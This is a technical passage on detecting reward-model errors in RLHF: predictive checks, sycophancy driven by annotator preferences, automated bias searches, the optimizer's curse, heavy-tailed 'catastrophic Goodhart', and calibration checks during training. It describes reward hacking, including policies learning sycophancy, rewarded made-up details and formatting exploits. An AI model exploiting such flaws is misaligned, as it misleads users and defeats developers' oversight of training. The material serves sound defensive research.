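The analyst can create the missing pairs by editing existing answers, for example by padding one without adding facts, and then ask people to compare the two versions. If everyone accepts that the edit leaves quality unchanged, the analyst doesn't need new labels, because an accurate reward model should score the two versions nearly equally. The assumption of equal quality needs checking, since an edit meant to change only an answer's form may also drop a qualification or make a claim clearer.

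Matched and edited pairs are designed to differ from the training data, so a model rejected on them fails on padded answers but may still fit the original labels very well. A richer model might give some warning before anyone made such pairs. If it represented facts and length as separate features, the training pairs would determine only the sum of their two weights, so its posterior would be uncertain about padding, unlike that of the length-only model.

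### When the labels themselves favor agreement

In the length example, people's judgments of edited answers correct the reward model. But annotators may themselves prefer the wrong answer, for instance because it feels more supportive or matches their own misconception. A reward model that learns this preference reproduces the labels, so it passes a check using $T_{\text{agree}}$. Because comparing real labels with replicated ones cannot reveal this fault, the analyst needs an outside standard, in this case that an answer correcting a false belief should be rated above one endorsing it.

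Shapira and colleagues work out which feature of the preferences predicts that optimization will make a policy more sycophantic. For a prompt $x$ that conveys a false belief, they draw agreeing and correcting outputs from the starting policy and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{A\,\text{agrees},\;B\,\text{corrects}}\left[\log\frac{P(A\succ B\mid x)}{1-P(A\succ B\mid x)}\right]$$

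If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the annotators' preferences exactly and the data are unlimited, $B(x)$ provably has the same sign as the average learned reward of outputs that agree with the false belief minus that of outputs that correct it. When $B(x)$ is positive, a small amount of optimization should therefore increase agreement with the false belief.

The share of wins is not a reliable substitute for $B$. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement. Estimating $B$ is also harder than counting wins, because a single label gives little information about the log-odds of a pair. A developer would need to have each pair labeled repeatedly, or use a second model to estimate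 the probabilities.

Strong optimization can reverse the prediction, because the outcome then depends on rare outputs with very high scores. In a construction by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of the correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. With a KL penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the ideal policy agrees more often than the starting policy. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it agrees much less often, because the few high-scoring corrections now dominate. If the roles were swapped, a few high-scoring sycophantic answers could make the policy more sycophantic even though the reward model favors correction on average.

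The prediction can also fail under misspecification. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing and two correcting outputs in which $B$ is 0.316, which clearly favors agreement, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the agreeing outputs an average reward 0.066 lower than the correcting ones. The preferences are cyclic. People prefer one agreeing answer to the first correction 98% of the time and the first correction to the second 94% of the time, but they prefer the second correction to that agreeing answer 64% of the time. Repeated comparisons of all four outputs would reveal the misfit.

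The prediction still holds under misspecification if $B$ is large compared with the model's average error on these pairs. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the learned reward is guaranteed to favor agreement when $B$ is above 0.56, which is the log-odds of winning about 64% of the time.

They first tested the learned reward. For each factual question with a mistaken hint from the user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection made a separate policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the prompts where correcting answers scored higher.

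This supports the step from learned reward to behavior. The experiments did not compute $B$ from human preference data, so the step from labels to learned reward rests on the proofs. The paper also acknowledges that part of the reward gap may reflect style, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and the experiment did not control for length or tone.

### Evaluator stress tests

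Stress tests edit outputs that a policy produces during training. The tester changes an output's form while preserving its content and measures how much the score changes. Suppose an answer scores 7 points, removing its headings and bold type lowers the score to 4, and removing its main argument lowers it only to 6.5. The policy has then probably learned to improve its formatting more than its arguments.

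*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for six heuristic detectors that do not edit outputs. A later version of the paper gives the same reinforcement learning figures for evaluator stress tests. The figures are therefore weak evidence that editing outputs catches exploitation.

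Three reinforcement learning experts labeled 2,156 training episodes and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.847). The researchers also used these episodes to choose the detection thresholds by cross-validation. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so the researchers counted an episode as exploitation if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and leave those episodes out of the accuracy figures.

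Two of the detectors compare the training reward with the true objective. One flags episodes in which the ratio between them departs from its normal value, and the other checks for a falling correlation. A developer who has only human preference pairs cannot use either one, because both require a true objective like those experimenters define for games and simulated robots. The environments were games, simulated robots, navigation tasks and three purpose-built tests, so it is unclear how the detectors would perform on a language model trained against a learned reward.

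### Searching for discrepancies automatically

A language model can propose discrepancies that an analyst might not think of. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a data set and the code of a statistical model, but not the data or the model's predictions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote test statistics as short Python functions, and CriticAL ran a posterior predictive check with each one.

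Trying many statistics makes a false alarm more likely. With 24 independent statistics and a threshold of 0.05, a correct model would fail at least one test about 71% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of statistics. A raw p-value must then be below about 0.002 to count as significant. But with only 100 simulated data sets, a statistic from a correct model has about a 1% chance of exceeding every simulated value. Its p-value is then zero, and multiplying it by the number of statistics leaves it at zero.

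In tests with artificial faults, CriticAL proposed 24 discrepancy measures for each data set. Its false-positive rate closely tracked the chosen threshold, and at every false-positive rate it found more of the faults than the fixed pair of mean and variance did. For example, when the true data had heavier tails than the fitted normal distribution, it proposed kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails.

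Li and colleagues also applied CriticAL to real data sets with models written by experts, and a second language model used the resulting criticisms to revise the models. The revised model beat the original by more than two standard errors of predictive accuracy in 82% of cases. CriticAL had a smaller advantage over a critic given only the model's code. Its revisions beat that critic's by the same margin in 53% of cases and lost in 29%.

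Many of the useful statistics summarized a subset of the data, such as radon measurements taken in basements. The same approach could suit preference data. For example, a reward model might correctly predict the overall win rate of longer answers but overrate them on yes-or-no questions. This remains a proposal because the evaluation covered Bayesian models of scientific data, not reward models. An analyst would also want to run the proposed checks on held-out pairs.

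In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched reward models directly. They showed a language model several answers to a prompt with their learned rewards and asked which attributes were more common in the high-scoring answers. They did not say they were looking for biases, so that the model would not be prompted to list ones it already knew. For each proposed attribute, another model rewrote answers to add or remove it while changing as little else as possible. The search kept the most promising attributes, generated variations of them and repeated the process.

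Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if the reward model favors it on average and a judge prefers the version without it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in place of people. For validation, they used rewriters from three companies, so that one rewriter's habits were less likely to explain a result, and applied a Bonferroni correction to the tests of both the reward model and the judge. They then removed duplicates and attributes that people would not find undesirable.

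The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and found 17 candidates in seven of the 20 topics it covered. On new prompts, with a stricter threshold of 0.01, ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Because seven failed even after so much filtering, a final test on unseen data is worth running, though a small real effect can also fail a strict test.

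On political questions, the reward model often favored answers with triple spaces between words. The search found this attribute from a single answer with a typing error. Another candidate, a made-up quotation from an official, led Wang and colleagues to test a broader attribute by hand. When a user asked about an event that never happened, adding false but plausible details raised the learned reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of that size implies that the version with false details would win about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

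A predictive check on edited pairs, labeled by a language model, tests for that kind of gap. It would miss a bias that the language model shares with the reward model. The reward model's biases can also vary by topic. On a broad mixture of prompts, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favored, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favored lists. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden the preference for lists.

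*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human labels to search for faults in reward models. It samples 50 preference pairs for each model. It retains a proposed explanation only if the model's scores contradict a clear human preference and editing the proposed attribute in both directions changes the scores as expected. The contradiction shows that the score is wrong, and the edits test whether the attribute is responsible. With only 50 pairs, the search is likely to miss rare faults.

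The reward model can also be used to search for its own failures. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which generates answers one token (roughly, a word or part of a word) at a time. To find bad answers that score too highly, it starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks, from that policy's most probable next tokens, one that raises the learned reward, with a term to keep the text fluent. To find good answers that score too low, it starts from a well-trained policy and picks tokens that lower the reward. An answer counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair.

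The main risk of a false alarm comes from generated answers that were meant to be bad but turned out good, or the reverse. Pathmanathan and Huang used Google's Gemini model to measure how often the answers kept their intended class. REFORM doesn't correct for multiple tests because it collects individual failures and does not test a general claim about the reward model. It doesn't explain the failures, so finding their common cause takes further analysis.

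On two data sets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, REFORM was better at finding good answers with low scores than random edits or prompts based on listed attributes. It did only about as well as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores, the kind a policy exploits. Retraining on the failures it found made the reward models more robust on average across four changes to the text (padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters), though slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

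## Why optimization exposes errors that ordinary checks miss

The searches described so far need a person or a program to propose where a reward model might be wrong. Optimization can also find these errors, because the outputs with the highest learned rewards include a disproportionate share of those that the reward model overrates, and a policy trained for high scores tends to produce them. With ordinary estimates, it is then inevitable that the policy's outputs will be somewhat worse than predicted, but a correct Bayesian model should have no such shortfall on average, so finding one is evidence against the model.

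### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate and expects to receive that value. If three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of one, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. If one option really is better, luck has less influence on the choice and the gap shrinks, but only slowly. When the true values of neighboring options differ by one standard error, the average gap is 0.54, according to the *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the original paper's figure of 0.22.

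Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the mistake lies in the naive estimate of what a choice is worth, though the choice itself may be sensible. The curse can occur even with a single option. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers one change that makes a system worse by one unit, measured with noise of standard deviation one. If developers accept the change only when it appears to help, the measurements they accept overstate its effect by 1.53 units on average.

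Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, treat the estimates as noisy data, and rank the options by their posterior means.

### Why posterior means survive selection

Let $D$ be the data, $r(y)$ the true reward of output $y$, and $m(y)=\mathbb{E}[r(y)\mid D]$ its posterior mean. An optimizer picks an output $\hat y$ using only $D$ and random draws that carry no information about the true rewards. Once $D$ and those draws are known, $\hat y$ is one particular output, so

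$$\mathbb{E}[r(\hat y)\mid D,\hat y] = m(\hat y), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \mathbb{E}[m(\hat y)-r(\hat y)] = 0.$$

This holds even if $\hat y$ had the highest posterior mean of a million candidates. It also holds for the average output of a policy trained on $m$, because that policy too depends only on the data and random draws. Preference labels determine only differences in reward, so for a reward model, $r(y)$ means the reward of $y$ minus that of a reference output, such as the starting policy's answer to the same prompt.

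A posterior distribution takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing the data. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this property in 1994. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates it with a simulation of ten drugs whose true effects have variance 1 and whose measurements add noise of variance 4. In theory, the expected true effect rises by 0.2 for each unit of measured effect. The fitted slope was 0.19 for drugs picked at random and 0.20 for those with the highest measurement of the ten.

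The posterior must include everything that influenced the selection. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, describes someone who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them into ten batches and reports only the batch with the highest mean. An analyst who sees just that batch has to correct for the selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, make the same distinction for product experiments, which need no correction when many different changes are each tested once, but do when one change is tested repeatedly and the analyst uses only the successful tests. A developer would make this mistake by fitting reward models to ten batches of labels and reporting the posterior from the most favorable batch.

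The prior also has to match the population of outputs from which the optimizer selects. If the prior on true rewards is standard normal, the true rewards of those outputs must follow that distribution, including in the far tail, where the winners come from. Senn observes that stating such a prior amounts to claiming knowledge of thousands of options, each measured with an enormous sample. That is why the winner's having beaten nine others makes no difference in the simulation.

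Changing the prior can greatly change the answer. In another of Senn's examples, the best drug measures 3, the others average 1, and the noise variance is one half. If the drugs' effects are independent draws from a known population, the winner's posterior mean is 2. If all the drugs in a class of 100 share one unknown effect, his formula gives about 1.0. Reward models usually have a bell-shaped prior on their weights, which researchers choose because it is convenient, not because it matches any population of outputs. In a comment on Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warned that selection by optimization can make conclusions far more sensitive to the prior. This sensitivity is useful for a check because a mistake that hardly affects typical outputs can become obvious among those selected by optimization.

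Finally, the expected shortfall of zero is an average over all the reward functions the posterior allows, while a developer faces only one. The winner for a single prompt can fall short by chance. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this chance variation if the errors are independent, but not if every winner benefits from the same overestimated weight, such as the weight on length. A shortfall therefore counts against the model when it is large compared with the posterior standard deviation of the average reward.

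### An error that ordinary averages hide

Suppose true rewards are standard normal, each measurement adds independent normal noise of variance 1, and an optimizer measures 100 outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. The measurements have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, and the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the selected output's measurement averages about 3.55.

True rewards and noise have equal variances here, so by the formula for normal noise in the first section, a model with the right prior and noise variance halves each measurement to predict the true reward. It predicts 1.77 for the winner, which matches the winner's average true reward. A model that assumes a noise variance of 0.25 multiplies measurements by $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ and predicts 2.84, which is too high by 1.06 on average.

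Without selection, this second model has an average error of zero, because both its predictions and the true rewards average zero. It also ranks outputs exactly as the correct model does, so it would get the same accuracy on held-out pairs and select the same winner. Correcting the noise variance would change the reward the developer expects but not the output the optimizer picks. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly points out that correcting a policy's estimated value cannot make an ineffective policy effective.

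A well-chosen check, such as comparing variances, would still find the error without any optimization. The measurements have variance 2, but the wrong model predicts 1.25. Preference labels don't show rewards directly, so with them the same error would appear as overconfidence about pairs where the model predicts a large difference in reward.

### A flaw too rare for a random sample

Random samples have more trouble with rare errors. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. Someone who labels 1,000 random outputs has a

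$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

chance of seeing no instance at all. Best-of-1,000 selection returns a flawed output whenever at least one is among the draws, which happens 63% of the time. Even when the random sample does contain the flaw, it usually contains only one or two examples, and an analyst could easily put a single odd label down to a careless annotator. Among 100 winners of best-of-1,000 selection there would be about 63.

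Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores at 10, higher than any other output, when the correct score is −2. The model scores all other outputs correctly. Its average error is 0.012 points over random outputs but 7.6 points over outputs chosen as the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples, because about 63% of those chosen outputs have the flaw.

More data does not necessarily help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case with unlimited, noiseless data. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the treatment goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at a treatment of 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. On data spread evenly over the range, its mean squared error is only 0.003, which looks excellent. But the line is highest at a treatment of 1, where it predicts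 0.995 and the true outcome is 0.

The toy length model from the earlier sections has the same kind of fault. Refitting the line on a separate sample gives the same line, so splitting the data does not fix the fault. Selection here does not contradict the result about posterior means, because no straight line matches how the data arose.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which evaluates an optimized policy with a fitted model, still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade in *Management Science* that optimized decisions with an estimated model, and 53 of them evaluated the result this way.

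### Exponential reweighting

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty favors high scores more gradually than best-of-$n$ does. Its ideal solution reweights outputs by $e^{r_\theta/\lambda}$. In the normal example, a policy optimized against the correct posterior mean has average predicted and true rewards of $0.5/\lambda$. With the model that understates the noise, the predicted average is $1.28/\lambda$ and the true average is $0.8/\lambda$. The shortfall is $0.48/\lambda$, so halving $\lambda$ doubles it.

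The share of outputs with the rare flaw changes much more abruptly. If flawed outputs score 10 and all others score 0, the flawed share rises from 0.1% under the starting policy to 13% at $\lambda=2$ and 96% at $\lambda=1$. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) concludes for this reason that a small prediction error on the starting policy's outputs does not by itself guarantee a good optimized policy.

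Exponential reweighting depends so strongly on extreme scores that the tail of the reward distribution can decide the outcome. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a distribution with $P(X>x)=1/x^3$ is heavy-tailed. When learned rewards are heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{r_\theta/\lambda}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, so the ideal reweighted policy doesn't exist.

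### When errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite mean. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy's average learned reward exceeds the target while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays within the limit. For language models, the proof also requires that each chosen token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, both of which hold in standard RLHF.

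The construction makes very high scores slightly more common. For the distribution with tail $1/x^3$, raising the probability of a score above 10,000 to one in a thousand increases the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Raising the mean of a standard normal distribution by 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

If true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the starting policy gains almost none of it, because so small a divergence can change its average only slightly. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays near its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Bounding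 the learned reward rules them out, but a policy can still exploit a rare error that makes some outputs score higher than all others.

They also proved that if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit.

To see whether reward errors have light or heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts generated by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but they judged light tails more likely. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny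 part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

Light-tailed error alone would not explain why gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are dependent, and they give an example. True reward is standard normal, and outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 count as mediocre. The score has normal error of variance 4 for mediocre outputs and is exact for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly all outputs with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper gives their average true reward as approaching 0. The limit is actually 1, because a mediocre output near the top of its range needs a smaller error to reach a given score. The example still works, because the average would grow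 without limit if the error were independent of true reward.

This is consistent with the result about posterior means, because a Bayesian model with the right error distribution would predict a low true reward for an extreme score. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and one output scores 10. With normal noise of variance 1, its posterior mean is 5. If the noise instead follows a heavy-tailed Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, the posterior mean is only about 0.4, because a very large error is far more likely than a very large true reward. Mudd and colleagues make the opposite assumption for product experiments at Meta, where rare large effects may be real. With the same noise variance and a typical effect size of one, their method would shrink the 10 only to 9.6. Ordinary outputs provide little evidence about which assumption is right, but measuring the true rewards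 of the highest-scoring outputs would settle it quickly.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in learned reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, which includes tails like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ but not power laws like $1/x^3$. They derive a similar limit for best-of-$n$, where learned reward can grow at most as a power of $\log n$. These results limit how much the learned reward can be inflated, but they do not guarantee that the true reward improves.

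Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising scores to a power as high as 10. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256, but the ranking of outputs stays the same. With a KL penalty, training became unstable, and gold reward no longer rose steadily with learned reward. Higher-order Rényi penalties gave smoother results. Because common open reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues present this as a stress test, not as evidence about existing reward models.

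### The size and growth of the shortfall

The size of a shortfall matters more than its existence. No reward model's posterior is exactly right, so some shortfall is always to be expected, and a developer learns nothing new just by finding one. In the normal example, where the true noise variance is 1, a model that assumed 0.9 would overrate the best of 100 by only 0.09 points, compared with 1.06 for the model that assumed 0.25.

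How the shortfall grows with optimization is more informative. The table compares the model that understates the noise with the one that overrates a rare flaw by 12 points.

| Outputs drawn | Understated noise: predicted reward | Understated noise: true reward | Understated noise: shortfall | Rare flaw: chance of selecting it | Rare flaw: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
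| 10 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 1.0% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.67 | 2.29 | 1.38 | 63% | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.36 | 2.72 | 1.63 | over 99.9% | 12.0 |

At 100 draws the two shortfalls are almost equal, so a single measurement there could not distinguish the models. With understated noise, the shortfall then grows slowly, in proportion to the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes is close to $\sqrt{2\log n}$ for large $n$. The shortfall stays at 37.5% of the predicted gain, and further optimization keeps improving the outputs. With the rare flaw, the shortfall grows about sevenfold between 100 and 1,000 draws.

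True reward is the predicted reward minus the overestimate, so it falls with further optimization exactly when the overestimate grows faster than the prediction. A developer can therefore compare several levels of optimization to distinguish a model that only overestimates reward from one whose errors are making the policy worse.

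## Checking calibration on the policy's own outputs

To check a reward model while a policy trains against it, a developer needs new labels on the policy's outputs, because optimization favors outputs that the reward model overrates. These labels show how well the reward model is calibrated, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer the outputs.

### Measuring calibration

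Let A be the current policy's output in each pair and B the starting policy's output for the same prompt. For pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the predicted probability, averaged over the posterior, that people prefer A, and let $y_i$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A reliability diagram sorts the pairs into bins by $p_i$ and plots the fraction of pairs in each bin where people prefer A against the bin's average $p_i$. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that people prefer the current policy's outputs less often than the model predicts.

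Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as an average distance from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its number of pairs $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions and needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose the current policy wins 60% of its comparisons. A model that predicts 60% for every pair has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions do not distinguish likely wins from likely losses. A model that correctly predicts 90% for half of the pairs and 30% for the other half also has an ECE of zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two models, at 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second (lower is better). For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report ECE but do not rank reward models by it.

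The Brier score also includes noise that no model could remove. If the model predicts 80% and the true rate is 60%, the expected score is 0.28, of which 0.24 is unavoidable. A rising Brier score during training may therefore mean only that the outputs in each pair have become closer in quality. The score is better suited to comparing two reward models on the same labels.

ECE ignores the direction of errors, and chance inflates it in small samples. With 200 labels spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.07. To look for exploitation, a developer can use the signed gap instead:

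$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)$$

This works only if A is always the current policy's output. Suppose the model predicts that the current policy wins 70% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the rest, while the true rates are 50% and 10%. The model then overrates the policy by 20 points on every prompt. But if the analyst assigns the labels A and B at random, A is the current policy in half of the pairs with a prediction of 70% and wins 50% of the time. In the other half, A is the starting policy and wins 90% of the time. The average is 70%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect.

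### Plots for win-or-lose labels

Statisticians often check calibration for continuous measurements with the probability integral transform (PIT), the predicted probability of a value no larger than the observed one. If the model is right, PIT values spread evenly between zero and one. PIT values for binary labels can't spread evenly, even if the model is right. For example, if a pair has a predicted win probability of 80%, its PIT value is 0.2 after a loss and 1 after a win.

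A randomized version, much like the uniform parametrization checks described earlier, draws a number between 0 and 0.2 after a loss and between 0.2 and 1 after a win. These numbers do spread evenly if the model is right. If the true win rate is 60%, about 40% of them fall below 0.2 instead of 20%. But the randomness adds noise, and a plot that pools all pairs doesn't show which predictions were wrong.

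Bar graphs of wins and losses are even less useful. *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* (2026) calls them a common mistake for binary outcomes, since a model that captures only the overall rate can reproduce them exactly. Reliability diagrams avoid that problem, but their appearance can change drastically with the choice of bins. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) therefore favors a calibration plot that uses the pool adjacent violators algorithm to choose bins from the data.

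The algorithm sorts the pairs by predicted probability and merges neighboring groups whenever the win rate falls from one to the next. If five pairs in order of prediction have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third and estimates win rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The analyst then uses the whole curve as the discrepancy in a posterior predictive check, repeating the procedure on replicated labels to see how far a calibrated model's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance.

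The algorithm assumes that higher predictions go with higher win rates, but exploitation can reverse this relationship. If people prefer the outputs with the very highest scores less often than those with moderately high scores, the merged curve is flat there instead of falling. It still lies below the diagonal, but an analyst needs ordinary bins as well to see the fall. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* also suggests plotting prediction errors against individual features. For a reward model, answer length could be one such feature.

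### What simulation-based calibration tests

A posterior can be too narrow, or wrong in other ways, because its computation went wrong, even if the model behind it is sound. Simulation-based calibration looks for this kind of fault. As Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe it, each round has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
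2. Simulate labels from it for the training pairs.
3. Fit the posterior to the simulated labels and take $L$ draws from it.
4. Choose a quantity, such as one output's lead over another, and count how many of the $L$ draws put it below its true value.

If the computation is correct, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $L$. Posteriors that are too narrow leave the true value outside the draws too often, so a histogram of the counts is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased ones produce a slope.

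*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) notes that the method also applies to variational and neural approximations, which matters for reward models because their posteriors are always approximate. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which Gelman and colleagues call substantial because every round requires a new fit. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 rounds per histogram bin, so a histogram with 20 bins takes about 400 fits. That many fits is feasible for a posterior over a network's final layer, but hardly for a whole reward model.

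*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that every parameter can pass a calibration check separately while the posterior is wrong about how the parameters vary together. A reward difference depends on many weights at once, so a developer should test reward differences directly, preferably between outputs like those an optimized policy produces.

None of this tests whether the model is true, because the procedure never uses a real label. In the toy length model, every simulated annotator's reward rises in a straight line with length, so a correct computation passes even though people dislike 2,000-word answers. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) extends the method by simulating data from a different model than the one it fits, which gives a rough measure of robustness to misspecification. The analyst could simulate annotators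 whose reward stops rising at 500 words, but this approach covers only the faults that the analyst thinks of.

Better inference can improve calibration on ordinary comparisons. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) confine the posterior to a small subspace of a reward network's weights. After each comparison, they update it using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. They report that on simulated control tasks, their method was calibrated at least as well as four other Bayesian methods. Their comparisons came from a fixed pool of recorded behavior, so the result doesn't show how good the calibration is once a policy optimizes the reward.

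### A check to run during training

A developer could check calibration on the policy's own outputs as follows:

1. Before training, choose the checkpoints to test and the size of gap that will raise an alarm.
2. At each checkpoint, sample outputs from the current and starting policies for fresh prompts, and record the reward model's predictions.
3. Divide the pairs into those whose current output has an unusually high score for its prompt and the rest. Label a larger share of the high-scoring group.
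4. Ask trusted people to compare the outputs without knowing which policy wrote which. Mix in some pairs written entirely by the starting policy.
5. Compute the gap in each group, and plot it over training together with the observed win rate.

Oversampling high-scoring pairs concentrates labels where errors are most harmful, since training reinforces those outputs. It also doesn't make a correct model look miscalibrated, because selecting pairs by score does not bias its posterior predictions. But the unweighted average gap over labeled pairs no longer estimates the policy's average gap. Suppose the developer labels 100 of the 200 highest-scoring pairs and 100 of the other 1,800, and finds average gaps of 20 and 2 points. The unweighted average is 11 points, but weighting each group by its share of all pairs gives an estimate of $0.1\times20+0.9\times2=3.8$ points for the whole policy.

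The pairs from the starting policy serve as a control. If the model is equally overconfident about them, the cause is more likely a change of labelers or general overconfidence than anything the policy has learned.

The gap between predicted and observed win rates is hard to interpret without the observed rate itself. Suppose the predicted win rate against the starting policy rises from 70% to 80% to 90% over three checkpoints. If the observed rate rises from 60% to 70% to 80%, the model overestimates the win rate by a constant 10 points, but training still helps. If the observed rate goes from 68% to 70% and stays there, the learned reward is rising without a matching gain in human preference. Once predictions approach 100%, they have little room to rise, so the developer should compare the current policy with a recent checkpoint instead of the starting policy.

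### How many labels the check needs

Let $p_0$ be the predicted win rate and $p_1$ the lower true rate that the developer wants to detect. With a one-sided 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation for the number of independent labels is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For $p_0=0.8$ and $p_1=0.6$, this gives 41.3, or 42 labels after rounding up. An exact test needs a few more because wins come in whole numbers. Smaller gaps are far more expensive:

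| Predicted win rate | True win rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 42 |
| 80% | 65% | 72 |
| 80% | 70% | 156 |
| 80% | 75% | 589 |

These figures apply to each group the developer wants to test separately. They also hold only if the prediction is exact, and uncertainty about the reward function raises them.

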